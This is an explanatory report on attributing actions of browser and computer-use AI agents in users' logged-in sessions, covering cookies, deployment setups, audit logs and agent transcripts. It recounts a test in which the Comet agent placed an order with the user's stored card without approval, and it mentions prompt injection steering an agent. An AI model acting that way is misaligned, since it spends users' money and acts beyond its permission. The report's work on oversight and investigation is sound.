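# Attributing the actions of browser and computer-use agents in users' logged-in sessions

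## How an agent comes to act inside a user's login

In computer security, attribution means establishing who or what carried out an action on a system. Websites have usually attributed actions in a logged-in session to the person who logged in. A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading web pages, clicking, typing and navigating. A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Both often work in accounts the user has already logged into, which complicates attribution because the website receives the agent's requests under the user's name.

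OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to its add-on for the Chrome browser, describes a typical task. The user asks the agent to open Salesforce, a customer database, and update a client's account from call notes. The agent opens the page in the user's own Chrome, edits the record and saves it. If the user is already logged in, no login page appears.

### How a login becomes a cookie

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, treats every request as new, so applications have to connect a click at 10:05 with the password the user typed at 9:00. When the user submits a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, the application checks them once and opens an authenticated session, the period after login during which it accepts requests as coming from one account. It generates a long random value for the session and sends it to the browser as a session cookie. The browser stores the cookie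 and attaches it to each later request to the same site. The application uses the value to find the account and its permissions, then processes the request. This continues until the session expires or the user logs out.

Having the cookie is therefore normally enough to act inside the user's login. The application receives a web address, some form data and the cookie, none of which depends on who or what is operating the browser. When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in 2026, it warned users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data and share them only with recipients they trust.

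Some applications add checks, such as rejecting a cookie sent from an unfamiliar device, which helps against a thief who has copied the cookie. An agent in the user's own browser passes that check because it uses the user's device, browser and cookie. Asking for the password again before a sensitive step does interrupt the agent, at least until the user enters it or lets the agent use a saved login.

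### The agent's loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that supplies it with a view of the page and carries out its choices. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, describes how agents perceive pages and act on them. The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The harness captures the page. It may extract text and structure, either from the browser's internal tree of page elements or from the accessibility tree, which browsers prepare for screen readers. It may take a screenshot instead, or use both.
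2. The model chooses an action. If it works from text, the harness has given every element an identifier, and the model names one: click element 1582, for instance. If it works from a screenshot, it gives the coordinates at which to click or type.
3. The harness performs the action in the browser or on the desktop.
4. The browser reacts much as it would to a person. If the click submits a form, the browser sends the request and attaches the session cookie. A new page loads, the harness captures it, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task finished or the harness stops to ask the user something.

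The third step varies most between products. Some agents are built into the browser, while others control an ordinary browser from outside, through a scripting tool such as Playwright or through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that Chrome offers to debugging software. Extensions can get similar powers by permission. According to *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the "debugger" permission lets Anthropic's agent click buttons, type text and take screenshots. On a Mac, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a desktop agent needs the operating system's Screen Recording permission to see the target application and its Accessibility permission to click, type and navigate in it.

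The model usually runs remotely. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Chrome's agent feature performs actions on the user's device while the model runs in the cloud. The browser sends page content to the agent's maker and receives instructions back, but the request to the website still comes from the user's browser.

Agents can also act without clicking one control at a time. Meta trained its Muse Spark 1.1 model to choose between writing a script and operating the controls directly, and to issue several actions at once, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. A proposed standard called WebMCP lets a web page offer tools that an agent can call without looking for a button, and OpenAI's desktop app supports these tools while the page is open.

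Browsers do little to prevent any of this. They block some operations, such as opening pop-ups, until the user interacts with the page, and they require the user's permission before a site can use the camera. Iqbal points out that these checks rest on the assumption that a person performs each action and sees each page.

### Four arrangements

The evidence a website receives depends heavily on where the browser runs and whose cookies it holds. Products in late 2026 use four broad arrangements.

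| Arrangement | Examples | Where the browser runs | Cookies | Network address the site receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with a built-in agent | Perplexity Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge | The user's device | The user's everyday browser profile | The user's |
| Extension in an ordinary browser | Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's Chrome extension | The user's device | The user's everyday browser profile | The user's |
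| Cloud browser | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, Meta's Muse | The provider's computer | A separate store, which fills as the user logs in to sites there | The provider's |
| Agent controlling the desktop | OpenAI's Computer Use | The user's device | Those of whichever browser the agent opens | The user's |

A request comes from the IP address of the machine running the browser. A company network or a VPN may substitute its own address, but it does so for both the user's requests and the agent's.

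Agents that act in a browser or desktop on the user's own device are local agents, even if their model runs elsewhere. Copilot in Edge, for example, runs all its actions in the user's browser and can use the browser's cookies, so it is automatically signed in wherever the user is, according to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*. Microsoft has been rolling out this consumer version to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. For companies, it opened a limited preview of agentic browsing in Edge for Business in May (Microsoft, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026) that by November, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent was generally available in the Edge sidebar to customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and that a preview let other companies' agents work in separate browser windows under an organisation's existing identity and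 security policies.

In January 2026, Google launched its equivalent, auto browse, for paying subscribers in the United States, announcing it in *The new era of browsing*. Auto browse can reach every site the user is signed in to. With permission, it can also log in to other sites through Google Password Manager, which fills in the saved login without sharing the password with Gemini.

Perplexity released its Comet browser for Windows and macOS in July 2025, made it free to download that October, and brought it to iPhones in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Comet (browser)*. TechSpot reports that Perplexity's servers may process page content, but passwords and login details stay on the device. According to a security assessment from United Nations University, Comet runs with the browser's cookies and session tokens, so a company's auditors will attribute its actions to the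 human user.

A browser extension also lets an agent act in the user's logged-in sessions, without the user having to change browsers. Claude in Chrome works with the accounts that are already open in Chrome. It is available on all of Anthropic's paid plans, though its side panel is still in beta, and users can also start it from the Claude desktop app or from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. OpenAI recommends its own extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in browser, on sites such as LinkedIn, Gmail and internal company tools. For a website, there may be little difference between a built-in agent and an extension, because both send requests from the user's device with the user's cookies.

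A cloud agent works in a browser that its provider hosts. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that takes on longer tasks, has a browser on a remote computer with its own cookies and sessions. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that this browser does not use the sign-ins on the user's device, so the user has to log in again. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the ability to log in this way to 25 August 2026. The user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser, out of the model's view, and OpenAI does not store it. The browser does keep the cookies, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* notes, and these reopen the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

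Meta began releasing Muse, a personal agent, in the United States in September 2026. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser that the user can watch. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the machine also stores the credentials for any service the user connects, and Muse can use them without seeing them.

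An agent with desktop control may use any application the user allows, including a browser. If the user is logged in to sites in that browser, the agent can use those sessions. OpenAI warns that sites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions "as coming from your account".

Some products fit more than one of these categories. The Claude desktop app contains a browser that is separate from the user's own, but Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a button that imports cookies, site by site, from browsers such as Chrome, Edge and Firefox. After the import, one account can have the same session open in two browsers on one device, only one of which the person normally uses. Google's Gemini Spark agent can switch browsers in the middle of a task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the agent may begin in the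 user's local Chrome and, if the user shuts the laptop, continue in a remote browser. The remote browser is a new instance, and the task stops at a login page until the user takes over. An investigator who knows only that someone used "Gemini" or "Claude" therefore does not know which machine sent the request.

Product names also change quickly. OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025 and retired it on 9 August 2026, moving its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three plugins that the app now offers: Computer for desktop applications, Browser for a browser inside the app, and Chrome for the user's regular browser. The browser inside the app keeps its own cookies and does not use the Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A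 user who moved from Atlas to ChatGPT could therefore have any of several arrangements, depending on the plugin.

### Why agents use the web interface

Many services offer an application programming interface (API), a channel for programs instead of people. Using an API tends to be faster and more reliable than clicking through pages, and OpenAI advises users to prefer a dedicated integration where one exists. A program that uses an API also commonly presents its own credentials, which helps the service tell it apart from a person using a browser.

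Using the web interface is more convenient than using an API. futurework.blog's *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026), an early look at Microsoft's agent, lists as the best uses portals, dashboards and internal tools that have only a web page, and old business software for which nobody will ever prioritise an integration. It also mentions cases where an API exists but getting access to it would be "a three-month project". An agent can avoid that work by using the session cookie the user already has, which opens every function the user can reach on the site, including those the API leaves out.

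### Logged-in and logged-out modes

Atlas had users choose explicitly between logged-in and logged-out modes for the agent. In logged-in mode, the agent used the sites where the user had already signed in, so it could read and send the user's email in Gmail. In logged-out mode, it could get only as far as Gmail's login page. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) presented logged-out mode as a way to limit the agent's access to sensitive data and the risk of its "taking actions as you on websites". But Atlas remembered the user's first choice as the default. In *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, Zenity Labs expected that a user who once picked logged-in mode would probably run most later tasks that way.

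Atlas is no longer available, but other products still distinguish between browsing with and without the user's logins. Microsoft advises Edge users to delete their cookies or start a new browser profile if they do not want Copilot to use their signed-in sessions. The built-in browsers in the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps and ChatGPT's cloud browser all start without the user's sessions.

A site can record an agent's actions under an account only when the agent is logged in. A logged-out agent leaves a network address and some technical details of the browser, as any anonymous visitor does. An agent may become logged in partway through a task, when the user fills in a login form or the agent gets permission to use a saved password. Logins are also separate for each site, so the same agent may be anonymous at an airline and signed in at the user's bank.

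### Account, software and decision

Attributing an action in an authenticated session means answering three separate questions, and evidence that settles one may leave the others open.

To process a request, the application uses the session cookie to look up the account that made it. The application's audit log, its record of who did what and when, usually shows that account's name.

A request in a logged-in session can come from a browser the user is operating, the same browser controlled by an agent, or a script using a copied cookie. The cookie is identical in all three cases, so it does not identify which software sent the request. An IP address that belongs to an agent's provider suggests a cloud browser, while a local agent may differ from its user only in details such as typing rhythm and pointer movement. Even a provider's address does not prove that the agent made a particular click.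 Users can take over ChatGPT's cloud browser from a phone, for example, and their own clicks then come from OpenAI's computer. In Chrome, a user can take over an auto browse task and hand it back in the same tab, so one session can contain both the person's actions and the agent's.

The user may have asked for the exact action, approved it when the agent proposed it, or set a broad goal and left the steps to the model. The instruction may also have come from text on a web page that the agent wrongly followed, an attack known as prompt injection. Products differ in how much they involve the user. Copilot in Edge seeks the user's attention for purchases, bookings and emails. The side panel of Claude in Chrome starts in a mode that works continuously and pauses only when something needs approval, and the extension can also run tasks on a schedule. Google tells users on its help page that they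 are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes, but that responsibility is not evidence of who chose a given step.

Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart store they had set up. Some of the time, Comet entered the address and card number stored in the browser and placed the order within seconds, without asking the user for approval. A real shop would have received an order from the user's own browser, paid for with the user's card, even though the user had only asked for a watch and no person had reviewed the payment.

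## What the application's audit log records

A shop or an employer tracing an action such as Comet's watch order usually begins with the application's audit log. Each entry has an actor field that names whoever acted. The application fills this field with the account it found through the session cookie, whether a person or an agent clicked.

### From click to log entry

Suppose a customer database shows a form with a client's phone number. A person or an agent changes the number and clicks Save, and the browser sends a request along these lines:

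```
POST /contacts/18842 HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Cookie: session=9f2c61d07be4
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

phone=555-0142
```

The first line of the request gives the record to change, and the last line gives the new number. The User-Agent string, whose name predates AI agents, is how a browser or program describes itself to a website. A program can use it to identify itself openly, as in the example request in IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that defines these messages, where a command-line tool identifies itself as curl/7.64.1. An agent that works in the user's own Chrome normally sends Chrome's usual string, because Chrome builds the request.

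The request doesn't show whether a person or a browser extension produced the click. It also omits the user's instruction to the agent, the screenshot the model worked from and any approval the user gave. If agents signed their requests, as some have proposed, the request would carry some more evidence.

The application takes the sender's IP address from the network connection. According to the IETF standard, organisations often group their requests through a proxy (a machine that forwards requests for others) for security or caching. A whole office may then share one address, so the address doesn't identify which laptop sent the request.

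In the most common design, which MDN's *Session management* describes, the server then looks up the cookie's value in its table of open sessions. In another design, the browser holds a signed token that contains the account details, and the server checks the signature.

From here on, the application works with an account, say r.keller, and rarely needs the cookie. The cookie's value is usually not logged, because anyone who read it in a log could take over the session. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers in *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* (2018) not to log session IDs. An application can instead log a harmless substitute that still groups the events of one session, but not all do.

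The application then checks whether r.keller may edit contact 18842. An agent in her session has exactly her permissions, so the check gives the same result whether she or the agent sent the request. If the edit is allowed, the database replaces the old phone number with the new one, and the old number is lost unless the application keeps a history.

Finally, the application writes its audit entry, which contains whatever fields its developers chose. OWASP's *CRV2 LoggingCode* suggests the date and time, the ID of the user performing the action, the action itself, and client information such as the IP address and User-Agent string. An entry with these fields would record the change well, but the developer has no better source for "the user performing the action" than the account from the lookup.

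### The 14:07 export

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Keller works in sales operations at a company whose customer database runs in the browser. At 14:02 she asks a local agent in her browser to merge duplicate customer records, and it starts work in one tab. At 14:05 she corrects a customer's phone number herself in another tab. The database's audit log shows a 14:07 export of 4,000 customer records under her name.

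The entry for her edit might look like this:

```
time:        14:05:31
actor:       r.keller
action:      contact.update
object:      contact 18842, field "phone"
session:     S-40771
ip_address:  203.0.113.24
user_agent:  Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
result:      success
```

And this is the export:

```
time:        14:07:12
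actor:       r.keller
action:      report.export
object:      report "All customers", 4,000 rows, CSV
session:     S-40771
ip_address:  203.0.113.24
user_agent:  Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
result:      success
```

The entries have the same actor, session, network address and User-Agent string, and differ only in the action and its time. Those four values would match whether Keller or the agent made the export, because both tabs belong to one browser profile on one laptop, and the browser sent the same cookie and User-Agent string with both requests. Any merges the agent completed would also carry these values.

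Several explanations fit the log. Keller may have exported the records herself. The agent may have exported them to find duplicates more easily in a spreadsheet, a reasonable way to do the job she gave it. One of the customer records may have contained text that the agent followed as an instruction. Malicious software on the laptop could also have used the session. The log doesn't establish that Keller made the 14:05 edit either; we know that only from the description of the case.

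Someone who finds the export entry without knowing about the agent will probably suspect the employee. Salesforce's *Report Event Type* explains that a large report can be a sign of fraud, and gives the example of a salesperson who downloads all the sales leads before leaving for a competitor. That is a sensible pattern to look for, and Keller's entry fits it.

### Fields in four widely used services

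Real logs are more detailed than these entries. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace cover email, documents and chat. Salesforce holds customer records like those in Keller's case. Okta lets employees sign in to their company's other applications, so its log records sign-ins and administrative changes but would not record an export inside the customer database.

| Service and log | Account | Network address | Browser or device | Usual retention |
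|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 audit log | UserId | ClientIP | UserAgent for SharePoint; ClientInfoString for mailbox activity | 180 days; one year for the main services with a premium licence |
| Google Drive log events | Actor | IP address | Device ID, type and operating system version | 6 months |
| Salesforce Report Export events | USER_ID | CLIENT_IP | CLIENT_INFO | 30 days by default, adjustable to one year, with a paid add-on |
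| Okta System Log | actor.displayName | client.ipAddress | client.userAgent.rawUserAgent | 90 days |

Vendors define the account field slightly differently. Microsoft defines UserId as the user who performed the action, and Google's *Drive log events* defines Actor as that user's email address. Salesforce's *Report Export Event Type* defines USER_ID as the ID of the user who is using Salesforce's services "through the UI or the API". None of these definitions allows for a second party acting inside the user's session.

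The UserType field in Microsoft's log distinguishes regular users, administrators, applications and other kinds of actor, including AI agents (value 11). For an AI agent, another field holds the agent's own ID in Entra, the Microsoft directory where companies keep their accounts. This should work well for an agent that a company has registered there. But an agent in Keller's session presents only her login, so the service would presumably record a regular user.

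The log's browser fields are only as reliable as the information the browser sends. Okta's *Where Does the UserAgent Information in System Log Come From* explains that Okta copies the User-Agent header into its log and does not control what the header contains. An odd string is a useful lead, but an ordinary one rules out very little because a script can easily send the same string as Chrome.

Google began adding device details to many of its Workspace logs on 29 April 2026. According to Google's *Workspace audit logs* (2026), administrators can now see the ID, operating system version and type (such as a Windows or Mac desktop) of the device behind a Drive action. These details could reveal that someone was using a stolen cookie on an unfamiliar machine, but they would not distinguish Keller's actions from her agent's, because both use her laptop.

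Salesforce has two fields that group events. SESSION_KEY identifies all the events in one session, and LOGIN_KEY links all events from a login to the logout or expiry. In Keller's case, they would show that the edit and the export followed from the same login. An investigator could then set aside the theory that someone had guessed her password and logged in separately, but would still have to choose between Keller, the agent and anyone who had copied the cookie.

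### Reads and other gaps

Agents read far more records than they change. To merge duplicates, an agent may search for a name, open a dozen records and compare them before it edits one. Applications often log these reads less fully than changes, even though customer data can leak without any record being changed.

In Google Drive, the event logged can depend on how a file is read. When a person opens a file in Drive's web interface, Google records a View event, and an agent that opens the file in the same interface would produce the same event. When an app reads the file through Google's API, the log shows "Item content accessed" instead. Google's own assistant, Gemini, produces an "Item content accessed" event only when it reads content outside the file the user has open in Drive for web.

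The same page lists other omissions. Google does not log a Print event when someone prints a file in a Google format, such as Docs or Sheets. The log shows a download when a user emails a Drive file as an attachment from Docs, but not when the user attaches it in Gmail. A person tends to use one of these routes out of habit, but an agent may take whichever one it finds on the page, so the completeness of the log can depend on a choice the user never noticed.

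A View event records only that the service delivered the content to a browser. It does not show that a person looked at the file. With a local agent, the browser may then have sent the page's text or a screenshot to the agent's maker, and the application's log does not record that transfer.

Other records depend on the subscription. Microsoft says Audit (Premium), its paid tier, provides information about when someone accessed mail items and what a user searched for in Exchange and SharePoint. Certain Teams fields also require a premium licence. One of them, AppAccessContext, gives the application context of an action and appears in events such as MessageRead. A company without the licence lacks this field, which could help distinguish messages read by an application from those read by a person.

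The difference is greater at Salesforce. The standard licence includes event log files for logins, logouts and five technical event types, kept for 24 hours, according to Salesforce's *Access and Use Your Event Log Files*. *Learn the Core Concepts of Event Monitoring* lists report exports among the events that require a full Event Monitoring or Shield licence. If Keller's company used Salesforce with only the standard licence, these event logs would show her login that morning but not the export.

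Even with the add-on, the Report Export log captures reports exported as "Details Only" but not those exported as formatted reports or in the detailed Excel format. For those, an investigator has to consult the separate Report log, which also has the row count. Someone who searches only the Report Export log could wrongly conclude that no export took place.

How long the evidence lasts depends on the application. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* gives subscribers a default of 30 days, which they can extend to a year, and a preview version of the documentation raises the default to one year. Okta keeps its System Log for 90 days and advises customers who need more to export it automatically. Microsoft keeps ordinary audit records for 180 days and offers ten-year retention as an add-on, but the ten-year policy does not cover records that predate the customer's creation of it. Google keeps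 most Workspace logs for six months, and its *Data retention and lag times* states that administrators can neither delete the data nor change the period. This protects the evidence from a dishonest administrator, but a company that wants to keep it longer has to copy it elsewhere before the period ends.

Logs can also be missing entries within the retention period. Salesforce warns that its event files "aren't a system of record for user activity", because outages and server moves can cause gaps, and repeated deliveries can cause duplicates. Google warns that in rare cases its logs may omit an event. A missing entry is therefore weaker evidence than a recorded one, and a duplicated export entry doesn't necessarily mean that two exports took place.

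Timestamps also need care when a case depends on a few minutes. Microsoft's CreationTime is the time, in Coordinated Universal Time, when the service generated the record. Google displays Drive events in the time zone of the administrator's browser and logs most of them when the action finishes, so a large upload may appear well after it began. Salesforce uses GMT, and its hourly files typically arrive three to six hours after the event. An analyst who combined these logs without converting their times to one time zone could easily put Keller's edit after the export.

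### Registered applications and the Okta Workflows example

Software can reach a user's data without a session cookie. A developer can register a program with a service, which gives the program an identifier called a client ID. When a user connects the program, the service shows a consent screen listing the access the program requests. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, a credential that the program sends with each later request. Most services use the OAuth 2.0 protocol for this. The service can then link each request to both the user who consented and the program that holds the token.

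An application's audit log can record both the user and the program that acted for them. In Google Drive's log, App name and App ID identify a third-party program, Actor identifies the user, and API method can show how the program fetched a file. A separate Impersonation field marks requests that an application made on a user's behalf under organisation-wide authority. According to Google's *Workspace audit logs* (2026), administrators who retrieve logs through its API have been able to filter them by the client ID of the app that acted since March 2026. According to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025), when Gemini reads a user's Gmail messages, the log shows "API" as the client type and Gemini as the application. An agent that opened the same message by clicking on it in Gmail would supply no client ID, so the log would not label it this way.

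A service that has both facts may still put only the user in the actor field. Okta Workflows is a product for automating administrative tasks, such as creating an account for a new employee. It is not an AI agent, but its entries raise the same problem. Okta explains in a support article why the System Log shows a person as the actor for what Workflows does:

1. An administrator connects Workflows to the company's Okta account and gives consent on the OAuth screen.
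2. Okta issues a token to the account that is logged in at that moment.
3. Workflows uses the token whenever a flow runs, perhaps months later and with nobody present.
4. Okta logs each action under the account of the administrator who consented.

Okta adds that this follows OAuth's design and is not strictly a problem. Someone reading the log can recognize these entries by the raw User-Agent string further down, which is "Azuqua", the name of the company Okta acquired the technology from. Okta gives administrators a query that finds all such entries: `client.userAgent.rawUserAgent eq "Azuqua"`.

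This search works because Workflows sends a distinctive user-agent string and Okta tells its customers what the string means. It would not identify a browser agent that sends Chrome's string. Okta logs whatever string the client sends, so the string is good evidence of routine activity, but someone could imitate Workflows by sending the same one.

The log may also name someone who did not perform the action. Okta notes that when several people share one Workflows connection, the log may show the credentials of the person who created or last reauthorised it, even if somebody else built the connectors. Similarly, according to Okta's *System Log Lists Specific User as Actor for Events Completed through API*, the log for a change made with an API token names the user who created the token, even if that user did not make the change.

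Okta recommends connecting Workflows through a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and is named accordingly, so the actor field shows that the action was automated. If an employee authorizes the connection from their own account instead, Workflows stops working when the company suspends that account or clears the employee's sessions. With a service account, however, the entry no longer names a person. An investigator can recover some of that information from separate events that Okta logs when somebody creates or saves a flow.

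A company could give a browser agent its own account in the same way, so the log would list the agent under its own name. But that account would need a licence and permissions in every application, which an agent in the user's session does not need. Some proposals use tokens that name both the user and the agent, so the company would not have to choose between them.

### When the agent runs in the cloud

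If Keller had given the task to a cloud agent, she would have had to log in to the customer database again in the remote browser, and the application would have opened a second session. The log would show a new login from the provider's network at about 14:02. Her edit at 14:05 would appear under the old session and the office address. If the export at 14:07 appeared under the new session and the provider's address, the analyst would have a strong reason to investigate the agent first.

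Other fields might also differ. If the remote browser runs on another operating system, the User-Agent string or the device details would probably show it. MDN suggests that a site may end a session when a sign-in comes from a new address or device, since this can indicate a stolen cookie. The log could then contain a security warning or a second login by the user. The actor field would still be the same, because Keller logged in to her own account both times.

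An analyst often starts with only an IP address that the employee has not used before. It may come from an agent, but the employee may also have been travelling, using a phone's connection or using a VPN. Google cautions that the address in its Drive log may belong to a proxy or VPN. Some logged addresses do not come from the user's side. Microsoft notes that for some services ClientIP can be the address of a trusted application, such as Office on the web, that called the service on the user's behalf. Salesforce replaces its own internal addresses with the label "Salesforce.com IP". An intruder with a copied cookie or a stolen password would also appear at an unfamiliar address, so an analyst who too readily attributes it to an agent could miss a break-in.

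The analyst can look up who owns the address to help judge whether the request came from a cloud browser. If the owner is a home internet provider, a cloud browser is unlikely, but a local agent is still possible. A data centre makes a cloud browser more plausible, but VPN companies and corporate proxies use data centres too. If the address belongs to the maker of an agent, the request very probably came through that company's cloud browser. Even then, Keller might have taken over the remote browser and clicked Export herself, so the analyst would need the agent maker's record of who was in control at 14:07.

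## What agent makers and employers record

The company that makes an agent usually receives more evidence about a task than the application does, because the model runs on the maker's servers. The user's instruction, the content of each page and the actions the model chooses all pass through those servers. In Keller's case, this evidence would include her request to merge duplicates and, if the agent made the export, the step in which the model chose that action. Her employer can use this evidence only if the maker keeps it and gives administrators access. That depends on the product and the subscription, and sometimes on a setting that someone had to turn on before the incident.

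### Records of use and records of actions

An administrator's console may show that an employee used an agent without showing what the agent did. Google (2025), for example, includes Gemini in Chrome in administrators' Gemini usage reports. Those reports could confirm that Keller used Gemini, but not that Gemini exported anything. OpenAI's *Governance* describes similar statistics for Codex, its agent for programming and desktop work. Administrators can see daily totals of conversations, turns and credits, and can break them down by user.

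Anthropic's Activity Feed is more precise because it lists individual events. A sample entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives the time, the user's email address, IP address and User-Agent string, and the event type "claude_chat_created". Such an entry could show that Keller started a conversation with Claude at 14:02 from the office network, but not her instruction or the agent's steps. Anthropic also lets a company's owners download a simpler audit log of the past 180 days. According to *Access audit logs*, that file identifies chats only by ID and omits their titles and content.

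A record of actions has an entry for each step. If the agent made the 14:07 export, its entry might look something like this:

```
time:    14:07:10
user:    r.keller
action:  click
target:  element 1582, "Export"
result:  page text "Exporting 4,000 records"
```

This would connect the agent to the export much more closely than evidence that it was running at the time. Such entries usually come from the agent transcript, the stored record of a user's instructions, the agent's steps and their results.

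### What the transcripts contain

Anthropic's documentation is the most detailed. According to *Retrieve session transcripts*, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can download sessions from the chat built into the Claude in Chrome extension. A transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls (structured instructions that tell the harness what to do) and the text those calls returned. Anthropic records these on its own servers as each request reaches the model, so companies don't need to install anything on the user's laptop. A click should appear as a tool call, and a page address should appear if Claude navigated to it or a tool returned it.

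In the transcript, administrators see only a placeholder for each screenshot the agent sent to the model. This is a serious loss when the agent clicks by coordinates, because the record may give a point on the screen without showing which button was there.

It also leaves out the model's private reasoning, so an investigator won't learn why Claude exported the records unless Claude explained it in a reply. By default, Anthropic cuts off each tool input and each piece of returned text after 10,000 bytes. An administrator can request up to about a megabyte of each, and should when looking for a prompt injection, because the malicious text may be far down a long page.

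All messages from one call to the model share a timestamp, so the record shows only approximately when a particular click happened. The user's software also sometimes sends Claude's earlier replies back as conversation history. If Anthropic can't match one of these to a reply it captured, it marks the authorship as unverified.

Anthropic cautions that these transcripts do not show what happened on the device. If Keller took over the agent's tab and clicked Export herself, the transcript would contain no tool call for her click. A transcript without an export step would therefore suggest that the agent didn't do the export, provided the transcript is complete.

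Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can send events in a common format called OpenTelemetry to a server run by the employer. Anthropic lists events for each prompt, each completed tool call and each decision to permit or refuse a tool. When an automatic classifier made the decision, the event includes its verdict. Each event also includes an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so an investigator could trace an action to one request and see whether software approved it.

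Current versions of Cowork omit the text of prompts and the details of tool calls, such as page addresses, from this record unless the employer sets a configuration key on each device. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* adds that Cowork sends no events until an administrator sets up the receiving server. An employer who does this the day after an export will have no events from the day of the export.

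OpenAI's *Governance* guide lists fewer details for Codex. Administrators can export prompts, responses, the user, the time, the model and the amount of text processed, but the guide doesn't list clicks, page addresses, screenshots or approvals. Keller's employer might be able to read her request and the agent's final summary, but the summary might not mention an export.

OpenAI nevertheless handles more data than this list suggests. It says its desktop agent takes screenshots, which are subject to the user's data settings. For ChatGPT's agent mode, Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT browser assistants FAQs* cites OpenAI documentation saying that screenshots and action logs remain available until the user deletes the chat and are removed from OpenAI's systems within 90 days after that. Magic Mirror sells security products, but here it is only summarising OpenAI's terms. If the summary is right,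 the best evidence may be in the employee's own chat history, which the employee can delete.

With Gemini in Chrome, too, the employee may see more than the administrator. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes a work log that the agent keeps in the browser tab and a label in Chrome's history for background pages the agent visited. Berschadski directs product management for Chrome Enterprise, Google's version of Chrome for employers. Google's *Chrome log events*, which covers the administrator's log, lists fields for the page address, file name, device and browser profile, but none for an agent. It defines the "Trigger type" field as the user action that caused the event, such as a file download.

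The log would therefore probably attribute the download of the customer file to Keller. However, that page dates from May 2026, and Berschadski wrote in August that Google was developing many more enterprise controls, so Google may have added a label for agents since then.

### Gaps in coverage

Anthropic captures a transcript of a Claude in Chrome session for the employer only if the employee is signed in to the company's Enterprise account and the company has switched on the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Visibility* makes the same point about sessions on employees' machines generally. A company on the cheaper Team plan can collect Cowork's telemetry but not these transcripts. In organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the export omits Claude in Chrome.

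Anthropic keeps local transcripts for six years by default, or for whatever period the company sets for its conversations. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period, and administrators can't recover them through the API after they're deleted.

The difference can affect people who seem to be using the same tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, an Enterprise company can make the extension's side panel run as a Cowork session, which requires Cowork in the cloud. An investigator looking for a side-panel task should therefore search sessions labelled Cowork as well as Claude in Chrome.

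The available records also depend on when the incident happened. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced Cowork transcripts in beta and acknowledged that they closed a gap. Sessions that ended before capture began do not appear in the transcripts.

OpenAI offers compliance exports to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the platform keeps logs for 30 days, and customers who want them for longer must keep downloading them. If Keller's employer discovered the export during a quarterly review, those 30 days could easily have passed.

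It is less clear whether OpenAI's export covers agents on the user's own device. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* (May 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that usage in local environments "is not available" through the Compliance API. In September, Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* described importing ChatGPT conversations and Codex tasks that ran in the cloud. Both companies sell products in this market, but PromptArmor is quoting OpenAI and Speakeasy is explaining how to use its own software. OpenAI's *Governance* guide, however, describes the export of Codex activity without limiting it to the cloud. An employer can check its own account by running a harmless local task and seeing whether it appears in the export.

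OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, as it stood in June 2026, stated that the since-retired Atlas browser sent no logs to the Compliance API, to security monitoring systems or to tools for gathering legal evidence. Agent activity might also fall outside a company's retention rules. Atlas was nevertheless on by default for companies with ChatGPT Business. Anyone investigating an action that Atlas took while these gaps existed has to rely largely on other records.

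Agent makers can fail to keep logs they have promised. OpenAI (2026) reported that its developer platform stopped writing some audit logs in February because a configuration value was missing. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in log volume and learned of the fault from a customer. Those logs cover programmers' use of OpenAI's API, so the fault may not have affected records of browser agents.

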